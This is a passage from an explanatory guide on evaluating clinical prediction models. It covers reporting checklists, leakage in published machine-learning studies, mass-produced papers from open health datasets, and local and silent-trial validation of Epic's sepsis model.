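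A paper can follow the TRIPOD+AI checklist and still describe a poor study. Authors can satisfy the item on study protocols by stating that they didn't prepare one, and the item on code by stating that the code isn't available. Collins, Moons and colleagues warn that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) sets out 34 questions for the reader of a study, 16 about how the researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it. For instance, a reviewer has to decide whether every predictor would be available when staff use the model, whether there is evidence that the researchers avoided data leakage, and whether they repeated every development step in each round of cross-validation.

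TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI treat artificially balanced training data differently. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should report why and how they balanced the data and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. A team that left its predicted risks too high without recalibrating could comply by saying so. It should still do badly on PROBAST+AI, because the reviewer has to judge whether the team recalibrated the model.

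Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published the REFORMS checklist in 2024 for studies that use machine learning in any science. Its 32 questions address many of the same topics as TRIPOD+AI, including leakage and whether the data support claims about a wider population. It suits medical studies that TRIPOD+AI doesn't cover, such as one that uses machine learning to sort cells into types.

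CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the usual checklist for reporting clinical trials when the trial tests an AI tool. Authors should state which version of the software they used, what staff did when its inputs were missing or of poor quality, how its output affected decisions, and what errors it made.

| Checklist | Who uses it, and for what | A problem it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors reporting a prediction model | Poor methods that the authors describe fully |
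| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers judging a prediction model | Faults that the paper doesn't mention |
| REFORMS | Authors of any study based on machine learning | Wrong answers, unless somebody checks the code and data |
| CONSORT-AI | Authors reporting a trial of an AI tool | Outcomes that somebody altered before the analysis |

None of them would have exposed the shifted gene lists at Duke, which statisticians found only by working through the data files.

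### Three items applied to an abstract

TRIPOD+AI includes a separate list of 13 items for abstracts. Here is an invented abstract that fails several of them:

> Sepsis is a major cause of death in hospital. We trained a neural network on the electronic records of patients at our hospital. It predicted sepsis with an AUROC of 0.94, outperformed existing methods and is ready for clinical use.

| Item | What is wrong | A possible correction |
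|---|---|---|
| The outcome and how far ahead the model predicts it | A warning one hour ahead and a warning two days ahead have very different uses | "Sepsis within 12 hours of the prediction" |
| The number of participants and of outcome events | The reader can't tell how much evidence there is | "We trained the model on 5,000 admissions (150 with sepsis) and tested it on 1,000 (30 with sepsis)" |
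| Performance with confidence intervals | The figure looks more certain than it is | "AUROC 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.00)" |

The corrected abstract shows that the result depends on 30 patients with sepsis, but it would satisfy all three items even if the model used information from after the moment of prediction. Suppose one input is whether the patient received antibiotics at any time during the stay. Doctors give antibiotics to treat sepsis, often after that moment, so this input partly reveals the outcome. A reviewer using PROBAST+AI should notice the problem when checking whether the predictors would have been available in time, if the paper lists them.

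### Journal policies and whether they help

Requirements differ between publishers and sometimes between journals from the same publisher. According to PLOS's *Best Practices in Research Reporting*, authors should follow the reporting guideline for their type of study and submit its checklist with the paper. PLOS's *Data Availability* also requires a statement on how others can get the data. If law or ethics prevents public sharing, as it often does with patient records, the statement must explain how other researchers can get access. In 2021, PLOS Computational Biology began requiring authors to share their code as well. BMJ assigns its journals to three tiers of data-sharing policy, so authors need to check which tier applies to their journal.

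It is too early to know how well studies follow TRIPOD+AI. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, which provides a scoring system for measuring this, came out only in December 2025. Reporting was still poor years after the original TRIPOD was published in 2015. *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, a study of cancer models, concludes in its full title that reporting "needs to be improved".

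Poor reporting also makes a study's quality harder to judge. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* is a systematic review of models that predict a dangerous complication of pregnancy. It used the older PROBAST instead of PROBAST+AI, partly because many papers omitted details such as calibration and precautions against leakage. The reviewers expected a full PROBAST+AI assessment to mostly measure what the papers left out and reveal little about actual bias. Many of the papers were older than PROBAST+AI, so their authors couldn't have used it.

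The evidence for statistical review is better than the evidence for checklists. In the randomised trial by Cobo and colleagues, adding a statistician to the reviewers improved the manuscripts, while suggesting that reviewers use a reporting checklist had no clear effect. The trial took place at one Spanish medical journal about twenty years ago, so it doesn't establish what would help with machine-learning papers now. Still, an editor who can add either another checklist or a statistical reviewer should probably add the reviewer.

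### What reviewers missed in the DEAP papers

DEAP is a public dataset of electrical brain recordings from 32 healthy people who each watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated their emotions. Many researchers have used it to train models that recognise emotions. Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, examined 101 of the resulting journal articles, published from 2017 to 2023. They looked for four faults that let the test data influence the model. Of the 101 articles, 88 had at least one of these faults and 46 had two or more.

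In 58 articles, the researchers appeared to have cut each recording into short pieces and put pieces of the same recording into both the training and the test data. Khan and colleagues repeated this mistake to measure its effect. With uncut recordings, their model was about 53% accurate at telling pleasant from unpleasant emotions, little better than guessing. Cutting each recording into six pieces raised the apparent accuracy to over 90%, and 60 pieces raised it to nearly 100%. When they kept all the pieces of each recording in the same set, either training or test, accuracy stayed at about 52%.

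Researchers fitted electrodes to a watermelon, recorded it for over an hour and gave the recordings random labels. When they used the test data to choose the settings of a model for detecting emotions, the model's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 77.6%. A watermelon has no emotions, so the whole increase came from this misuse of the test data.

Khan and colleagues found most of these faults just by reading the articles. Only eight articles had a working link to code or a finished model, and most of those links didn't provide enough material to repeat the work. Khan's team argues that peer reviewers, who had the same text, should have noticed the faults too. Some other problems took even less technical knowledge to spot. Seven articles reported results that might have been due to chance and didn't say so. Of the 21 articles that compared their model with earlier ones in a table, 13 left out at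 least three better models that had already been published.

The figure of 88 is somewhat uncertain because Khan and colleagues counted a fault whenever the wording gave them reason to believe it had occurred. A few authors may have done the work correctly but described it badly, and others wrote too vaguely for anyone to tell. The audit covers frequently cited articles on a single dataset, so it doesn't show how common these faults are in clinical journals. Khan and colleagues recommend that everyone make their code accessible, but they share their own only on request.

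### AI systems as reviewers

If a careful reader can find leakage in the text of a paper, an AI system might be able to as well. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) gave six AI systems a paper on recognising gestures from a drone's camera. The gesture researchers had filmed six members of their laboratory, used 90% of the data for training and 10% for testing, and reported 99% accuracy. They had almost certainly tested the model on the same people it was trained on. All six systems identified this problem and concluded that the accuracy was probably inflated.

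The test used only one paper, which was not about medicine and had an unusually obvious fault. The prompt told the systems to look for data leakage and where to find it. Varga included no sound paper for comparison, so a system that called every paper flawed would have got a perfect score. Critics had already written about the flawed paper, and their criticism might have been in the systems' training data.

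If most submissions are sound, a system that catches every flawed paper can still be wrong in most of its warnings, as with alerts on a ward. Newer systems than the ones Varga tested may well be better at this, but they need testing on sound papers as well as flawed ones.

Until someone has done that, AI systems seem better suited to preparing a review than to deciding its outcome. In a recent systematic review, *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, ChatGPT helped find the relevant passages in each study and suggested PROBAST+AI ratings. Two people then checked every assessment, and people made the final judgements. An editor could similarly have an AI system draft questions for the authors, such as whether any patient appears in both the training and the test data.

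### The NHANES papers

Reviewers normally judge one paper at a time, which makes it hard to see one of the biggest recent problems in medical publishing, the search for statistically significant results in public data without a hypothesis. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (Mainous, 2025) describes how a group can do this by comparing the variables in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) with each other. For this survey, the US government interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years and tests samples in the laboratory. The latest survey has over 700 variables, and anyone can download the data and use free software packages to load them straight into an analysis program.

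*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) identified 341 papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a disease, published in 147 journals between January 2014 and 9 October 2024. About four appeared each year until 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The search covered only papers with certain words in the title, so there may be many more.

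The main statistical fault is running many tests and reporting only the significant results. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which happens 5% of the time when there is no real effect. If they tested 700 variables that have nothing to do with depression, about 35 would still appear to be linked to it. They could publish a paper on each of those 35 without mentioning the other 665 tests, and every conclusion would be wrong even if the calculations were correct.

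Depression was the most studied disease, with 28 papers. Each reported a significant link, nearly always with something different, and none corrected for the number of links that researchers had tested. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction to all 28 together. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each one by the number of tests (28) and by 3.93, and divides by its rank. The 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/28, and allows for many of the variables being related.

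| Factor linked to depression | Published p-value | Rank | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 0.002 | 13 | 0.017 |
| Muscle mass | 0.008 | 15 | 0.059 |
| Vitamin D in the blood | 0.032 | 23 | 0.153 |
| Blood pressure | 0.044 | 28 | 0.173 |

Only 13 of the 28 links remained significant after the correction. This doesn't prove that the other 15 are false. Two of the papers linked depression to physical activity, for example, and only one of them passed. But the correction counts only published links, so it is too lenient if researchers also tried hundreds of others and dropped them.

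Many researchers also used only some of the survey years, which gave them another way to find a significant result. Fourteen papers examined the same blood measure of inflammation, and ten of them left out available years. Two of these linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other using data from 2017 to 2020, although suitable data covered 1999 to 2020. Suchak and colleagues can't tell whether anyone chose the years to get a particular result, but the researchers who left out years should have justified the choice.

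Some of the papers are also redundant. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers that examined the same factor and the same outcome as at least one other. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

Suchak and colleagues suspect that paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts for paying clients, wrote some of the 341 papers with the help of AI. They don't accuse any particular paper, and they accept that many of the reported links are of real interest. A reporting checklist wouldn't stop the bad papers, because such papers often use real data and appropriate statistical methods, as Richardson and Spick (2025) point out in *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*. Even if authors disclosed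 everything about their own analysis, a reviewer would still need to know about the other 27 papers on depression.

### Nine datasets with too many papers

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for similar surges in papers on 36 health datasets. They used the number of papers from 2014 to 2022 to forecast the next three years. Nine datasets had far more papers than forecast. Together, these nine had 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025, about 11,600 above the forecast. The number of papers mentioning genomics, used as a comparison, grew only 1.4-fold.

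| Dataset | Contents | Growth in papers, 2022 to 2025 | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US deaths and other public health statistics | 17.4-fold | Open |
| TriNetX | Hospital patient records | 8.0-fold | Institutional licence |
| FAERS | Reports of suspected side effects of drugs | 5.6-fold | Open |
| FinnGen | Finnish genetic and health data | 5.5-fold | Application, but open summary results |
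| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of disease worldwide | 3.2-fold | Open |
| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | 2.9-fold | Application |
| NHANES | US health survey | 2.4-fold | Open |
| UK Biobank | British genetic and health data | 2.3-fold | Application, but open summary results |
| MIMIC | Intensive care records | 2.3-fold | Approved users |

The titles also became more alike. The share of papers on CDC WONDER with "trends" in the title rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. Authors in China accounted for the largest part of the overall growth, but most of the growth in TriNetX papers came from the United States, and Spick and colleagues link it to medical schools and conferences there.

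FAERS is the most worrying case for patients because a misleading paper could frighten them away from a useful drug or hide a real danger. Doctors and the public send in its reports voluntarily, so the data can't show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it.

Spick and colleagues counted papers and compared titles, but did not assess each paper. Some of the growth may be legitimate, for example because UK Biobank has released new data. The researchers also can't distinguish paper mills from individual researchers who use AI to write more papers. Their results are good evidence of a sudden change in how people publish, but they don't show that 11,600 papers are wrong.

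### Rejection at submission

Some journals have struggled to handle the number of submissions (Byrne and Stender, 2025, *More science friction for less science fiction*). In 2025 two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, began automatically rejecting most papers based on public health datasets. DocCheck's *Demokratisierung der Wissenschaft oder Beibehaltung exzellenter Standards* reports that PLOS makes an exception if the authors have done additional work to show that their findings are robust. Frontiers had published 22% of the 341 papers that Suchak and colleagues found.

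The Journal of Global Health requires authors who use open datasets such as NHANES to complete a long checklist. Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*. Their concerns include papers that merely republish parts of the Global Burden of Disease results. Suchak and colleagues also recommend that journals appoint dedicated statistical reviewers, as some have already done.

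Automatic rejection can penalise good work. About half of the 2025 papers on the nine datasets were within the forecast, and a rule based on the dataset's name affects them too. It is probably hardest on researchers who can't afford to collect their own data. Lumbard and Routledge (2025) argue in a PLOS Medicine editorial that open data also help expose fraud, because other people can check the results. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025) reply in *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices* that the same openness supplies the material for mass-produced papers.

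Rumi Chunara, a New York University researcher whose work sometimes relies on public data, calls the journals' policies reasonable in NYU Tandon's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets*. She says checklists like the Journal of Global Health's take a lot of time but lead to good work.

Spick and colleagues would prefer to control access to the data and have researchers register their analyses in advance. Controlled access alone may achieve less than they hope, since TriNetX, CHARLS and MIMIC already restrict access and are still among the nine data sources. NCHS (2026), the US agency that runs NHANES, intends to keep its data public. It considers analysts and the institutions that publish their work responsible for the studies' quality.

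PLOS's exception seems the best of these policies, because a careful author can meet it and a paper mill would find it burdensome. An author using open data can register the hypothesis before looking at the results, use every available survey year or explain why not, and report how many links they tested. The most convincing step is to confirm the finding in a second dataset. Suchak and colleagues note that a correction for multiple tests may then be unnecessary, because the author is testing one link chosen in advance.

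## Testing a tool on the hospital's own patients

Prediction models often do worse in a new place, so a hospital needs to test a tool on its own patients before relying on it, which is called local validation. Many hospitals have tested the Epic Sepsis Model, for example, and got very different results. Epic Systems, a leading EHR company, released the model in 2018. Every 15 or 20 minutes, it scores each adult patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and the hospital decides which score triggers an alert.

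### Version 1 and the clinicians' own suspicions

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not treated with antibiotics in time, so an alert might have made a difference in few cases.

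In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the tool's claimed and actual accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that the model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised, though he didn't think Epic's calculations were wrong.

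Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They checked for orders of antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, any of which suggests that staff already suspect sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria.

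| Scores included in the test | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A hospital that included every score in its test would have thought the model was good, but the model did no better than chance on the scores that could have given staff new information. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a high score could mean only that a doctor had started treatment. Performance also dropped partly because the records contain less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51.

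The alerts were also late in Houston, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*. The model flagged 7,183 visits, and 2,253 of the flagged patients had sepsis at some point, an apparent positive predictive value of 31%. But about half of these correct alerts came after the sepsis had begun, so only about 16% of all alerts were correct and came before the sepsis began.

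A model's accuracy can differ between hospitals, even within one network. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65 for version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. At the nine sites that belonged to a single network, AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in the network's hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson said that most of the studies in the review concerned the company's first-generation models and that Epic advises customers to validate models locally.

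### Version 2

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of patients with sepsis.

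| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2 also performed much better than version 1 when the researchers excluded scores recorded after clinicians had begun to act, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 used version 2. Hospitals still using version 1 have a strong reason to test version 2.

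The 60% sensitivity in the table overstates the share of sepsis patients the model catches, because it leaves out those who developed sepsis before the model could give a usable score. The researchers excluded them because version 2 isn't reliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% amounts to about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

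Staff could also see version 2's alerts during the study. An alert may have prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Because these orders were part of the definition of sepsis, they would have made the model look more accurate. The number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the sites introduced version 2, so the effect was probably small. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

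### Why most of Michigan's alerts were false

Michigan's PPV of 13% follows from three numbers: 4.1% of patients had sepsis, the sensitivity was 60% and the specificity was 83%. In a group of 10,000 patients:

- 410 have sepsis, and the model flags 60% of them, or 246.
- 9,590 do not have sepsis, and the model wrongly flags 17% of them, or about 1,630.
- The model flags 1,876 patients in total, and 246 divided by 1,876 is 13%.

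A hospital can repeat this calculation with its own sepsis rate before buying a tool. MetroHealth had less sepsis than Michigan but a higher PPV (20%), because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of its patients without sepsis.

### Why a hospital can't copy another's threshold

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis patients, and Emory needed 37. The invented scores below show what would happen if two such hospitals swapped thresholds. Each row lists ten patients' highest scores before they developed sepsis.

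| Hospital | Highest scores of ten patients with sepsis | Caught at 14 | Caught at 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 6, 9, 12, 14, 19, 24, 31, 42, 60 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 11, 18, 26, 33, 37, 45, 52, 61, 74, 88 | 9 | 6 |

If hospital A used hospital B's threshold, it would miss eight out of ten patients with sepsis. If B used A's, it would catch three more patients but also flag many more people without sepsis.

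Hospitals use different thresholds for the sepsis model partly because their patients differ and partly because each hospital has retrained the model. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean the same thing at two hospitals, and it doesn't mean a 14% risk of sepsis at either. A hospital also can't keep its old threshold when it changes version. Epic recommended 5 to 8 for version 1 and suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2.

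### Results per patient and per prediction

A patient who stays for three days gets 288 scores if the model runs every 15 minutes. Researchers can evaluate the model on one score per patient, usually the highest, or on each score separately. The two methods can give very different results for the same model.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis after 60 hours in hospital, and the score is above the threshold at every hourly check from hour 11 onwards. This is one success if results are counted per patient, but if they are counted per prediction, and an alert is correct only when sepsis follows within eight hours, the last 8 of the 50 alerts are correct and the other 42 are false alarms.

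In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They used version 2 with a threshold of 25 and did not retrain it.

| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

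Tuttle and colleagues argue that the per-patient method overstates the model's performance. It ignores false alerts long before a patient develops sepsis, and it selects which scores to count using the time of onset, which nobody knows in advance. Patients without sepsis also stayed a median of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

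The drop is sometimes smaller. In Wong and colleagues' study, the AUROC per prediction was 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. That study used retrained models and a different way of combining the predictions, and either could explain the difference.

A hospital should choose the method that matches how staff will respond to alerts. If one alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the per-patient result is a reasonable guide. At Wong and colleagues' four sites, staff would have had to assess 4 to 8 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis at some point in the stay. If each alert interrupts a nurse and requires immediate action, the per-prediction result matters more. By that measure, staff would have had to assess 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours.

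Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for several hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though it doesn't make them more accurate. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, because early false alerts had silenced later alerts that would have come just before the sepsis. A hospital should therefore test the model together with the silencing rule it plans to use.

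### Defining the outcome and replaying past data

Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, set a good example for other hospitals by testing version 2 before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which covered 198,494 visits and stays at nine hospitals.

The team had to decide what to count as sepsis, and compared three common definitions.

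| Definition | Main use | Patients with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The scores were the same in all three rows. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gave the highest PPV at every threshold, largely because more patients met that definition. A hospital that picked its definition after seeing these results could make the model look better or worse, so clinicians should choose the definition first, based on which patients they want to treat sooner.

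Someone also has to check that the database query finds the right patients. Dutta and colleagues did this by reviewing 35 randomly chosen records. Clinicians should read some records of patients who supposedly did not have sepsis, too. Sepsis-3 requires orders for cultures and antibiotics, so if staff missed a case completely, the test would count that patient as not having sepsis.

The next step is to run the model on old records and compare its scores with what happened. This is quick and can't affect anyone's care. It also requires the team to match each of the model's inputs to the right field in the hospital's records. Mass General Brigham retrained the model on about 250,000 visits and stays from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024.

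The replay should include a version of Kamran and colleagues' check, using only scores recorded before staff first acted. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when the team kept only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 with only scores from before the first lactate test. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not drop significantly before clinical recognition, but the lactate result suggests that some of the model's accuracy still depends on what clinicians have already noticed.

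### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live data but staff don't see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) defines a silent trial as testing a tool in its intended setting without affecting patient care or the hospital's operations.

A silent trial can reveal problems that can't be seen in a replay of old records. An old record contains every laboratory result, including ones that arrived hours late or were corrected the next day, while a live model has to work with whatever has arrived. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that past data may not reflect the current mix of patients or how staff now work. A silent trial also avoids a weakness of Wong and colleagues' study, because nobody sees the alerts and so they can't change which patients get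 cultures and antibiotics.

At Mass General Brigham, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes from March to August 2024. The team kept the same version and settings throughout and found no decline in the weekly AUROC. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a much smaller silent test at a London children's hospital, of a model that predicted how long heart patients would stay. The test covered 1,052 admissions over six months, and the results were summarised monthly. Developers of an NHS system for chest X-rays used their trial results to choose its settings and prepare its safety documents, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

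The number of patients with the condition matters more than how many months the test runs. If a tool catches 60 of 100 patients with sepsis, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 50% to 69%. If 3% of patients have sepsis, a hospital needs to observe about 3,300 patients to get 100 cases.

Hospitals have little official guidance on testing a tool on their own patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes huge variation in how hospitals run silent trials and what they measure. An international group called Project CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to mivision. A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, so a hospital still has to introduce the tool carefully after it passes.

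### Setting the threshold by workload

The threshold with the best statistical balance between sensitivity and specificity may produce more alerts than staff can handle. For patients admitted through the emergency department at Mass General Brigham, that threshold was 18. It caught 69% of the patients with sepsis, but it flagged 36% of all patients in the group, and only about one in five of those flagged had sepsis.

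If a hospital admits 60 such patients a day, a threshold of 18 would flag about 21 of them, of whom about four would have sepsis. If a nurse needs ten minutes to assess each flagged patient, the assessments would take about three and a half hours a day, and repeat alerts would add to that. A hospital that can spare only two hours must shorten the assessment, find more staff, or raise the threshold and miss more cases.

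Staff shouldn't give antibiotics because of an alert alone. Dutta and colleagues found that at least half of the model's alerts were false (a PPV of 50% or less), even at scores that few patients reached. The model had a positive net benefit only when false alerts did little harm.

### Checking subgroups

One threshold can work very differently for different patients. Tuttle and colleagues' results by age, at a threshold of 25, are a clear example:

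| Age | Patients with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 35% | 99% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 59% | 91% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 67% | 68% |

The model missed about two-thirds of the young patients with sepsis and wrongly flagged almost a third of the older patients without it. The overall specificity of 88% doesn't show either problem. The miss rate for young patients is imprecise because so few of them had sepsis, but it is high enough for a hospital to warn staff not to be reassured by a low score in a young patient.

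Performance was similar for men and women and did not differ greatly between racial groups. Wong and colleagues also found no major differences by race or sex beyond what they would expect given how common sepsis was in each group. However, both studies would miss any bias that arose because doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group. The definition would classify the overlooked patients as healthy, much as the insurance algorithm treated lower spending on Black patients as a sign of better health.

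Hospitals should also compare the tool's performance across departments. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC per prediction was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. A hospital could reasonably switch on the alerts only in the emergency department.

### Deciding in advance what would stop deployment

By the end of a silent trial, a hospital has often paid for the tool and put months of work into it, so people may be tempted to excuse a poor result. Writing down the minimum acceptable results before the trial makes this harder. Dutta and colleagues set two reference points in advance, a sensitivity of at least 80% and a PPV of at least 15%. With the Sepsis-3 definition and a threshold of 9, the model's sensitivity was 82%, but its PPV was only 11%. They used the reference points only to describe the model, but a hospital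 that required both would have had to reject that threshold.

A hospital's rules for a sepsis alert might look like this. The numbers are only examples, and each hospital should choose its own.

| Measure in the silent trial | Don't switch the tool on if |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the current alert or warning score | The new tool catches no more patients for the same number of alerts |
| Warning time before staff first acted | The median is under one hour |
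| Workload | Staff would need more time for the alerts than managers have agreed to provide |
| Missing scores | More than 5% of patients have no usable score |
| Subgroups | Sensitivity in any large group is more than 15 percentage points below the average, and nobody has a plan for those patients |

The hospital should also name the person who can say no, preferably somebody who did not choose the tool.

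### What a small hospital can do

Small hospitals have too few cases to copy Mass General Brigham. Its two smallest hospitals, both classed by US regulators as critical access hospitals, had only 102 patients with sepsis between them in five and a half months. If a hospital measured a sensitivity of 60% on 50 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to 72%. Retraining the model on so few cases would risk overfitting, and most subgroup results would be meaningless.

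A small hospital can more easily measure how often its alerts are right. Suppose it sees 33 patients a day, 0.9% of whom develop sepsis, and the tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 96%. The hospital would get about three alerts every two days, and about one in eight would be right. In a silent trial of 100 days, a doctor and a nurse could read the records of all 150 or so flagged patients. If 18 of them had sepsis, the PPV would be 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 18%. That estimate would be precise enough for the hospital to decide whether the alerts are worth having.

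To look for missed cases, hospital staff can list every patient treated for sepsis in the past year and check whether and when each patient's score would have crossed the threshold. This takes no statistical software. The most important thing to check is whether most scores rose only after the doctor had ordered antibiotics, because the alerts would then have come too late to prompt treatment. For a better estimate of sensitivity, the hospital can pool its cases with those of similar hospitals that use the same version and settings, or ask the vendor for results from hospitals of its size.

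## How hospitals and regulators approve tools

A local test gives a hospital evidence about a tool, but somebody still has to decide whether staff may use it and take responsibility for the decision. Regulators review some tools before companies can sell them. Many others reach patients with no review except the hospital's own, and hospitals differ greatly in how much they review.

### From request to approval

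*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, issued in September 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), is the nearest thing US hospitals have to a national standard. The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of US hospitals, and CHAI is a clinician-led group that includes technology companies. The guidance leaves each hospital to write its own procedure.

A sensible procedure starts with an inventory of every model the hospital already runs, including those that came with the EHR and those that staff built. The list can be long. In a 2025 survey analysed in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), hospitals with at least one use for AI had an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses listed. The hospital then adds each new request to the inventory, with the requester's name and the decision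 the tool should improve.

Next, the hospital assigns a risk tier. The guidance suggests basing it on how close the tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. A tool that informs treatment needs more frequent checks than one that helps with paperwork. A tool that sounds administrative can still affect care. For example, if a clinic double-books patients whom a program predicts will miss their appointments, those who do turn up will wait longer and may get less of the doctor's time.

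The hospital then asks the vendor how and on which patients it tested the tool, how it looked for bias, and whether it will test or adjust the tool on data like the hospital's own. The contract should specify who monitors the tool and require the vendor to announce updates. The hospital should also ask how the vendor makes its money. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments in advance and earn part of their fee from the savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and reversed more than half of the decisions not to approve, which raised the share approved to 84%.

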